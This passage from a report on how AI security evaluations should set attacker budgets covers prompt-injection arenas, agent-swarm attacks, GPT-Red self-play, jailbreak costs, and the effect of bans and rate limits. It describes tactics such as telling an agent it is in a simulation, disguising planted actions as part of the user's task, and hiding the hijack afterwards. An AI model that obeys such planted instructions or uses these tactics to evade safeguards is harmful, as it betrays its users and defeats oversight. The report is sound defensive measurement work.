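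Success rates per attempt also depend on who is attacking. Nasr and colleagues held their own competition with more than 500 participants, who sometimes did better against a defended agent than against the same agent undefended. Against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.5% of submissions succeeded with the Protect AI filter, compared with 12.8% without it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because attackers had already practised on the undefended one, rather than because the filter helped them.

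On every model, the number of successful attacks in the arena rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line should have curved upwards if participants had been steadily learning, and flattened if they had been running out of weaknesses. But it includes repeated successes in easy scenarios, so it doesn't show how quickly participants broke new ones. For some models, the line steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an attack that worked widely. In one family of 63 near-identical attacks, participants told the agent it was inside a simulation. That family succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

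Attacks found on resistant models transferred best to other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker with a large budget may therefore do well to develop attacks on the most resistant model available and reuse them on others.

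Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has the collection of attacks, which took 1.8 million attempts to build.

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans because it sets the combined results of several hundred people against a single search. Of the three participants who tried every scenario, one succeeded in 75% and the other two in less than 69%.

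### A swarm against current models

By late 2026, the old human-written attacks rarely worked on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 safety report, in which attacks replayed from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The paper, also from Google DeepMind, shows that this low rate guarantees little against an attacker who keeps searching.

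The experiment uses 100 scenarios built from 249 simulated tools. In each, the agent works on a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attacker tries to make the agent call one particular unrelated tool, such as one that logs a blood pressure reading, with nearly exact values. A program scores the agent's next step from 0 to 1. Calling the right tool earns 0.4 points and correct values earn the rest, so the attacker can tell when it is getting closer. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a success.

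The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts on the target, so the group has up to 320 queries per scenario. Every team starts with a different strategy from a database. The agents run in parallel but can look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. The search stops as soon as one agent succeeds.

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by a swarm of copies of itself in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the full 320. The table gives the results for all seven targets as attack success rates. Its last column shows the highest success rate that independent attempts could have reached by 320 queries, estimated from the result at 150. They would reach that limit only if all scenarios were equally hard.

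| Target | Success within 150 queries | Within 320 | Limit for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the swarm's success rate more than doubled when its budget doubled. The rate was eight percentage points above the limit for independent attempts, as one would expect if agents learn from failures and gather around promising leads, but with only 100 scenarios the excess could be due to chance. The success rate was still climbing steeply when the test ended at 320 queries, so the final figure of 34% gives little indication of where it would level off.

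A real attacker should expect lower success rates than these, for two reasons. All the Gemini models ran without their safety classifiers or any other outside defence against injected instructions. The goals were also harmless, so a model that would refuse to forward a password had no such reason to refuse here. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model obeys planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful action, as in the tool chains described earlier.

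In a smaller test, the team left the defences on and used a version of the swarm run by GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service. The swarm succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. The same attacker model had succeeded in about 89% of scenarios with harmless goals against an undefended Gemini 3.6 Flash within 150 queries. Because the goals, defences and query limit all differed between the two tests, they don't show how much of the difference in success was due to the defences.

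The study also has no condition in which a single agent uses all 320 queries. The swarm's effectiveness may come from its notes and shared leaderboards, or a good model working alone might do as well with the same number of queries.

### Learning from one target to the next

The swarm draws its strategies from a database of earlier successes. In the main tests, Kurakin and colleagues filled this database beforehand by attacking an older Gemini model, then left the database unchanged. They also tried starting with an empty database, either keeping it empty or adding to it after each successful attack. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the figures are success rates within 150 queries.

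| Attacker | Empty throughout | Filled beforehand, frozen | Empty at first, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

Strategies found on an older model helped the weaker attacker a lot but barely helped the stronger one. Both attackers improved when they learned from their attempts during the attack. For Gemini 4 Argon, this learning cut the share of scenarios that withstood attack from 35% to 5%.

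When the swarm updates its database as it works through the scenarios, its attack on the last one can draw on more than that scenario's budget of 150 queries. It can also use everything learned on the first 99, which might be tens of thousands of queries. The success rate per scenario then describes an attacker who targets many similar agents in a row, which is a reasonable picture of a professional criminal, rather than one who starts with no prior learning. The team reports no test of updating with Gemini 4 Argon as the target, so the 34% may understate what the swarm could do to it with an updated database.

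### How much the attacker's ability matters

The number of queries is hard to interpret without knowing which model is the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues ran the same swarm with four Gemini models as the attacker, again allowing 150 queries and hiding the target's reasoning.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
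| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

None of the Flash attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario, so a tester who had only those models would have reported a perfect score after 15,000 queries. In a separate comparison with apparently the same settings, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in about 1% of scenarios, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in about 3%. The three Flash models hardly differ from one another as attackers, and most of the increase in success comes with the step up to Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

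Letting the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the hidden reasoning of its target, Gemini 4 Argon, also raised the attack success rate from zero to 8%.

The team found in the records that Gemini 4 Argon's agents checked the leaderboard more often and switched sooner to whatever was working. They were also better at making the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's own task. The team suggests that skill at this kind of attack correlates with skill at hacking in general, since Gemini 4 Argon also had by far the highest score of five attackers on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. However, five models is a small sample, and attack success and ExploitBench scores correspond only loosely among the other four.

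Training can further improve an attacker's ability. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it by self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks and rewarding a varied group of defender models for resisting them and finishing the user's task. Against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack, but a varied group forced it to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. The training used about as much computation as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent production model.

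GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 then tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, carrying lessons from one to the next. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of a vending machine business that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An attacker who can practise on a copy can do most of the searching there, without the real target's owner seeing it.

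OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison as one of average success rates. It can't be the share of scenarios that people broke in the original arena, because even the most resistant model there fell in 35%. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks against the target before submitting anything. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write one attack without querying the target, and did much better once it could query it. Some of the gap between 84% and 13% therefore comes from the feedback and extra tries.

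### Comparing developers' own figures

Developers now publish attack success rates for their newest models, but they count different things. The table lists some of these rates, including those for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Attack | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark of planted text | Success after 1 and 15 attempts | 0.1% and 1.0% |
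| Claude Fable 5.1 (coding product, mostly answered by Opus 4.8) | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts; scenarios | 9.26%; 78% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, planted text in arena scenarios | Average over attempts | Below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, attacks in the user's own message | Attacks | 0.05% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm, harmless goals | Scenarios within 150 and 320 queries | 13% and 34% |

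No two of these models faced the same combination of attacker, goals and budget, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The two figures they are most likely to compare, "below 4%" for GPT-5.6 and 34% for Gemini 4 Argon, are also in different units. With an average success rate of 4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts could break anywhere from 4% to 98% of the scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across them.

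Comparisons within one developer's test are sounder, and they show that models are getting harder to break. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. With the same attacker and 150 queries, the swarm broke 97% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% on Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the agent's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

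GPT-5.6's results need a qualification, because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on attacks and tasks held back from training, including the strongest half of the attacks and all agentic coding tasks. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. The low end partly reflects selection, since some attacks were included because they had worked so often before, and labelling errors keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, the attacks succeeded far more often than 0.05% of the time, and an attacker with a different style from GPT-Red's might find weaknesses that neither test found.

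## What an attack costs in computation, time and money

Most of the budgets so far have been numbers of queries or attempts, but some queries take far more resources than others. An attacker can fill in a ready-made template in a second, or spend hours of computation on a text and send it once. Either way, it counts as one query. An attack actually uses computation, working time, fees for using the target, and accounts that the provider may close.

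### Why long conversations cost more per query

A model has no memory of its own between turns. The software around it sends the whole conversation again with every new message, so each turn rereads everything before it. If every attacker message has u tokens and every reply has r tokens, the target reads

$$uT+(u+r)\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens over T turns. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table applies this to twenty queries, with messages of 100 tokens and replies of 400.

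| Attempts × turns | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 4 | 17,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 × 5 | 22,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 × 10 | 47,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 × 20 | 97,000 | 8,000 |

The price rises less steeply than the number of tokens read, because providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the single long conversation costs about three times as much as twenty fresh queries. Caching narrows the gap further, because the provider stores its work on the earlier text and charges less for rereading it. If cached text is charged at a tenth of the normal price, the 97,000 tokens would cost about as much as 18,000 at full price.

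The effect is larger for agents because their tool results can be long. Without caching, an agent that takes in 5,000 new tokens at each of 50 steps reads about 6.4 million tokens in total, although its final history is only 250,000 tokens long. A malicious user pays for this reading, but when an attacker plants text in a web page, the agent's user pays.

### Measuring attacks in computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. One pass of a text through a model takes about 2PL operations, where P is the model's number of parameters and L is the text's length in tokens. The total for an attack includes the passes through the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

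They then vary the query limit λ from one to ten. For each limit, they record the average computation spent per goal, $\bar C(\lambda)$, and the share of attacks that have succeeded, $\hat R(\lambda)$. Plotting the second against the first gives what they call a risk-compute curve. They also report the computation at which an attack first succeeds at least half of the time:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\geq 0.5\}.$$

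The team compared three attacks on HarmBench goals. The gradient search is the GCG attack described earlier. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request after reading the target's reply. The template attack picks at random from eight known disguises for the request. The table gives $C_{0.5}$ in TFLOPs (trillions of operations).

| Target | Gradient search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
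| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, gradient search needed about 18 times as much computation as templates to succeed half the time. At the ten-query limit, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 94% for templates. Counting queries hides most of the difference in computation, because each step of gradient search counts as one query but includes a gradient calculation and 128 trial passes through the model.

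Gradient search took twenty times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects much more against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to attack. For templates, the total includes the judge's computation, which stays the same whatever the target's size and so limits the increase. Gradient search's success rate at ten queries fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack.

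Safety training didn't make every attack harder. SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, took slightly more resources to break with templates and PAIR than the ordinary model did. But gradient search succeeded on 67% of goals against SafeRL and only 36% against the ordinary model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search finds.

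The absolute figures are doubtful. A single verdict from the judge should take about 30 TFLOPs by the paper's formula and stated text lengths, yet the reported total for templates on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. Correcting this would add proportionally more to the attacks that use the least computation, narrowing the gap between them and the rest. All the targets had 8 billion parameters or fewer, none of the attacks adapted to a defence, and the gradient search ran for ten steps, which is short for that method.

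These attacks also took little computation in absolute terms. Gradient search on 200 goals took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per goal. The computation required would hardly deter anyone from attacking models this small.

### The price of a working jailbreak

Well-defended commercial models are more expensive to break. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars for four of them. They built attacks by combining 67 known techniques and tested them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber harms. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without changes, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

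| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The averages divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one cares more about the expected cost of finding the first, which Timm and colleagues estimate roughly as

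$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per query}\times\text{queries per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried}.$$

They raise the result when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, since a search is less likely to find ten versions of one idea than ten separate ideas. The adjusted figures are $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain, except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives only $24 for cyber harms on Grok, presumably because it uses the simpler average. FAR.AI also cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools, and aren't market prices.

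The cost depends heavily on how the attacker organises the search. The estimates above assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs the full 103 queries only on the rest. Without this initial screening, the estimate for chemical requests rises from $102 to $719 on Grok and from $307 to about $3,300 on Gemini.

Expertise made an even larger difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar estimates leave out the expert's pay and the cost of building the tools.

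For the two models that resisted every attack tested, the report states that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. This figure is a statistical bound on random search. It is the same for both models, although their prices differ, and it would have been lower if the team had tested fewer candidates. It therefore reflects how much the team tested more than how strong either model's safeguards are. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better on the most robust models.

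### Expert hours to a jailbreak

Expert time is another measure of an attack's cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second.

The testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a publicly known attack, and the seven hours inventing a new one. The second developer may have blocked the known attacks, which would explain part of the increase. That is an improvement, but it could disappear if someone published the new jailbreak. The testers had spent two years attacking such systems, and UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

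The time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between types of harm as between models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated their extra safeguards on biology. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the published figures come from only a handful of models.

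The cost of an attack doesn't rise automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. It attributes improvements in robustness mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the newest results from UK AISI. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, including some that worked throughout long agent tasks. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the filters' verdicts in real time. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

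This may be consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI tested the model after those fixes, used only fixed attacks and had no inside information about the safeguards. A few hours of expert work could also cost much less than $14,200, so the high price of random search doesn't rule out a cheaper attack by a skilled team.

More computation doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of skill. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That would cost around a million dollars, assuming a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. With the best jailbreak from the search, it solved 10% before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and none afterwards. The jailbreaks that UK AISI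 developed in hours appeared to preserve the model's abilities, though its testers knew more than an ordinary attacker would.

### Why the next success can be nearly free

Finding a universal jailbreak is a fixed cost, which the attacker can spread over every later use. If finding it costs F and each use costs c, the average cost of m uses is

$$\frac{F}{m}+c.$$

Seven hours of work spread over 1,000 requests comes to about 25 seconds per request. People who copy a published jailbreak don't have to do the work of developing it.

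DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an extreme case in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). It refused every harmful request sent directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked without changes on all of the test requests. The researchers estimated that this attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

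An old jailbreak won't always transfer so easily. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. A company that runs its own model can keep blocking attacks as they become known, which limits how many times an attacker can use each one. DeepSeek can't block attacks on copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies will keep working.

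A reusable jailbreak is particularly useful against agents, because a harmful task may take hundreds of steps. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns. This is true if a refusal forces the attacker to restart the whole task. With a 90% chance of getting through each step, an attacker would complete a 50-step task in only about one run in 200. But if the attacker can retry just the failed step, the task takes about 56 tries on average, and the number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A universal jailbreak reduces the number of tries further by making each step likely to succeed the first time.

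### What falling prices do to a fixed budget

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that prices may be falling between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study that found prices fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and threefold on another.

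If prices fell tenfold a year, a sum that buys 100 attempts today would buy 1,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. In the earlier example with α = 0.4, the attacker's success rate would rise from 60% of goals to about 84% and then 94%. An evaluation fixed at 100 attempts would therefore represent an attacker with less money each year.

The model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of turns. A budget ten times as large therefore pays for a conversation only about 3.2 times as long, unless caching makes the rereading cheaper.

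These calculations assume that the target becomes cheaper to query too, as it would if the attacker kept attacking models of the same ability. But a new flagship model may cost as much per query as last year's did. Falling prices apply more directly to the models that attackers use to write and score attacks, and the same money buys a more capable attacking model each year. Cheaper computation doesn't reduce every cost, however. If computation makes up half the cost of a $100 attack, a tenfold fall in its price reduces the total only to $55.

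Attackers can also run some of these models themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind frontier models. An attacker who writes and tests attacks on such a model pays no per-query fees, and no provider can monitor the work.

### Rate limits, bans and detection

Providers can slow attacks by limiting how fast an account can send queries, even without making the model itself more resistant to them. At a limit of 100 queries an hour, the agent swarm described earlier would need just over three hours to send its 320 queries, which would inconvenience an attacker but not stop one. A search with hundreds of thousands of queries would take months on one account.

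UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports an automated attack that took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's safeguards, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. The tests ran on accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI says a normal account would probably have been closed after repeated flags.

Bans could therefore cost such an attacker far more than the queries do. Suppose a provider closes each account after 1,000 queries on average, and a new one costs $10. Then 660,000 queries use up 660 accounts, which cost $6,600, twenty times the $330 spent on queries. The same policy would cost almost nothing to an attacker who needs only 100 queries. It would also matter less to someone who develops the attack on a different model and sends the target only the finished version.

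The penalties OpenAI describes for suspicious accounts include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to sensitive abilities, suspension and bans. Its systems also look for patterns across conversations, which could reveal a search for a working attack even if each message looks harmless. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

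There is little public evidence of how much these measures reduce attack success. Most of the studies described so far don't model bans. A direct test would have to compare the same attack on ordinary and exempt accounts. Bans are also of limited use against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker may have no account with the provider. The queries come from the agent's user, whom the provider has no reason to ban.

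## What attacker budget an evaluation should assume

A tester has to set the attacker budget for a particular threat, based on who is attacking, what they want, how often they can try and what they lose when an attempt fails. An account ban can stop someone who needs hundreds of thousands of queries, but it doesn't stop someone who plants hostile text on a web page, so no single budget describes both attackers.

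### From the threat to the number

A curious user trying to make a chatbot misbehave might hold five conversations of up to ten turns, perhaps starting with a jailbreak they found online. They have no software to automate the attack and will soon lose interest. Evaluators can match this budget by measuring ASR@5 with ten-turn conversations and a collection of published attacks.

If an attack has a 0.01% chance of succeeding in each conversation, one user with five conversations has about a 0.05% chance of success, but 200,000 such users of a popular product will have about 100 successes between them. The success rate per user is a sensible measure if the worst outcome is an offensive joke the user asked for. But if a single success could help someone build a weapon, the developer has to plan for a million conversations instead of five.

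For a funded attacker with automation and many accounts, an evaluation can start by estimating how many queries the attacker can afford. Suppose the attacker has $10,000, each query costs one cent, and the provider closes each $10 account after 1,000 queries. Including the accounts, each query costs two cents, so the attacker can afford 500,000. With 50 accounts running at once, each limited to 100 queries an hour, the attack takes about 100 hours. UK AISI's automated attacks on commercial safeguards, described earlier, used more than 500,000 queries.

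Few evaluations can run 500,000 queries on every goal, and a real attacker wouldn't do that either. They would put most of their budget into finding one attack that works on many goals. An evaluation should therefore set a total budget for all goals and let the attacker use what it learns from one goal on the next. A more capable attacker can also partly make up for having fewer queries, as the agent swarm did when it ran on a stronger model.

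Someone who plants text on a web page makes one attempt each time an agent reads the page. If the text hijacks 0.1% of visits, and agents make 10,000 visits, the expected number of successes is

$$10{,}000\times 0.001=10.$$

If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each of 10,000 independent visits, at least one success is almost certain, and the total will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. A 0.1% success rate would look excellent in most benchmarks, and it is the rate Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 after one attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The rate per visit would have to be under 0.01% to keep the expected number of successes below one, and under about 0.0005% to keep the chance of any success below 5%.

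Whether visits are independent affects the chance of at least one success, but not the expected number. Suppose the text has a 10% chance of working on the current version of the model, in which case it hijacks 1% of visits, and otherwise it hijacks none. The average is still ten successes, but the attacker will usually get none and occasionally get about 100.

ASR@N is the wrong measure for this threat because it counts a goal once, however often the attacker reaches it. Each hijacked agent is a separate victim, so the tester needs the success rate per visit and an estimate of the number of visits in which the attack could do harm. If 3,000 of the 10,000 agents can send email, an attack that needs email gets 3,000 attempts. The provider could also limit the number of victims to about one by blocking the page after the first success, but only if somebody notices, and the attacker can plant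 an instruction for the agent to hide what it did.

### Practice and live attempts

An attacker may have tested thousands of versions of a page before publishing one. The budget therefore includes both practice queries made elsewhere and live attempts on the real target. If practice raises the success rate per live attempt from 0.1% to 20%, one live attempt has about the same chance of success as 223 unpractised attempts have of producing at least one success. The target's owner can limit or watch only the live attempts.

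An attacker can download an open model and practise on it unseen. With a closed model, they can open an account and build an imitation of the target agent. The provider may notice the practice attacks, but the agent's owner won't. OpenAI's GPT-Red practised in much this way on a simulated vending business before attacking the real one. An attacker can also practise on a different model, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks found on weaker models tend not to transfer to more robust ones, so this is least useful against the most robust model on the market.

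An evaluation can let the attacker practise on some user tasks and then score its finished attacks on others, as CAISI did in its hijacking tests. It should also report the practice, because otherwise the finished attacks look as if they took only one try.

A small stated budget can leave out a large amount of preparation. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked SecAlign and StruQ, two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. They state the attacker's budget as 20 to 35 tokens of optimised text placed around a fixed instruction. Choosing those tokens took 500 rounds with 512 candidates in each, or 256,000 trial passes through the model for every test example. The attacker ran all of these on its own copy of the model and had a single live attempt.

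### A standard number, a curve or the attacker's gain

The simplest policy is to give every evaluation the same budget, such as 100 attempts per goal. Readers can then compare models, and a developer can see whether a new version is more secure than the last. Critics can object that the number is arbitrary, that it represents a poorer attacker each year as prices fall, and that rankings can reverse at a larger budget, as they did in the ToolShield comparison. The best defence of a fixed budget is that a comparison needs only a shared number, even if it is unrealistic, and whoever sets the standard can raise it over time. But a good result at a budget chosen only for comparison is no reason to think that a model is secure enough to release.

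Pandya and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve of attack success against attacker budget. They think a strong defence should show only a small increase in attack success when the budget grows a lot. They also point out that the usual limit of 20 tokens doesn't reflect any real threat, because someone who controls an email or a web page can write as much as they like.

Their own curves for SecAlign compare GCG, the gradient search described earlier, with a new attack called ASTRA. ASTRA first looks for tokens that make the model concentrate its attention on the attacker's instruction, then starts GCG from those tokens. The table gives the share of 40 examples on which each attack made the model begin its answer with a chosen word.

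| Tokens before + after the instruction | GCG, Llama-3-8B | ASTRA, Llama-3-8B | GCG, Mistral-7B | ASTRA, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

A test only at 20 tokens would have made the defended Llama model look fairly resistant to ASTRA. With five more tokens, the attack succeeded nearly three times as often. But those five were the first tokens that the attacker could place before the instruction, so their position may have mattered more than their number.

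The results for ASTRA on Mistral also show that a small increase in attack success doesn't by itself indicate a good defence. The success rate rose by only 7.5 points over the whole range because it was already 75% at the start. With a good defence, the success rate starts low and rises little as the attacker's budget grows. Newer models have since replaced both of these, but adaptive attacks also broke a later version of SecAlign, as described earlier.

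Measuring a curve often takes only a little more work than measuring a single point. A search of 320 queries that records the query at which each attack goal was first achieved gives the full curve up to 320 without further runs. Prompt length and conversation length take more work to study because each setting needs its own run. A curve doesn't tell a developer whether to release an agent, so the developer still has to choose a point on it based on the threat.

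A budget tied to the attacker's gain offers one way to choose. If a success is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, an attempt with success probability p is worth making when

$$pG>c,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{G}.$$

If a successful attack earns $2,000 and each attempt costs two cents, the attack is profitable as long as more than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, so the evaluation should consider budgets of around 100,000 attempts. If bans and monitoring raise the cost to $2 per attempt, the evaluation only needs to consider budgets of around 1,000 attempts. For a planted web page, an extra visit costs the attacker almost nothing, so the budget depends on how many agents read the page.

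Nobody knows the attacker's gain, G, very well, and some attackers don't want money at all. The victim's loss can also be far greater than that gain. A tester can use a range for G, or replace it with the most that a criminal group or a government might plausibly spend. Even a rough estimate can show whether the attacker's budget is closer to 100 attempts or 100,000.

The estimate should also differ between goals. CAISI's five malicious tasks, for example, would do very different amounts of harm. Attempts to run a malicious script often succeeded, and could enable further attacks. Attempts to steal a user's files and demand a ransom succeeded less often, but would matter far more than sending an innocuous email. It makes sense to spend more of the testing budget on goals like these, where a real attacker would persist longer and a success would do more damage.

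These policies work best together. The tester sets the largest budget worth considering based on the threat, records the curve of attack success against budget as far towards that limit as resources allow, and includes a few standard budgets so that the results can be compared with other evaluations.

### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

The largest attacker budget worth considering is often too large to test. The Beta model described earlier forecasts how many goals on a fixed list attackers will achieve with more attempts. A company with millions of users also needs to know how dangerous the worst of many new queries will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting this.

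They begin with a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will face after release. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1%, so a query may look harmless when a tester samples one answer. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the sample and fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the curve is

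$$-\log Q(n)=Cn^{-k},$$

where C and k are positive constants. Statistical theory on extreme values gives some reason to expect this shape.

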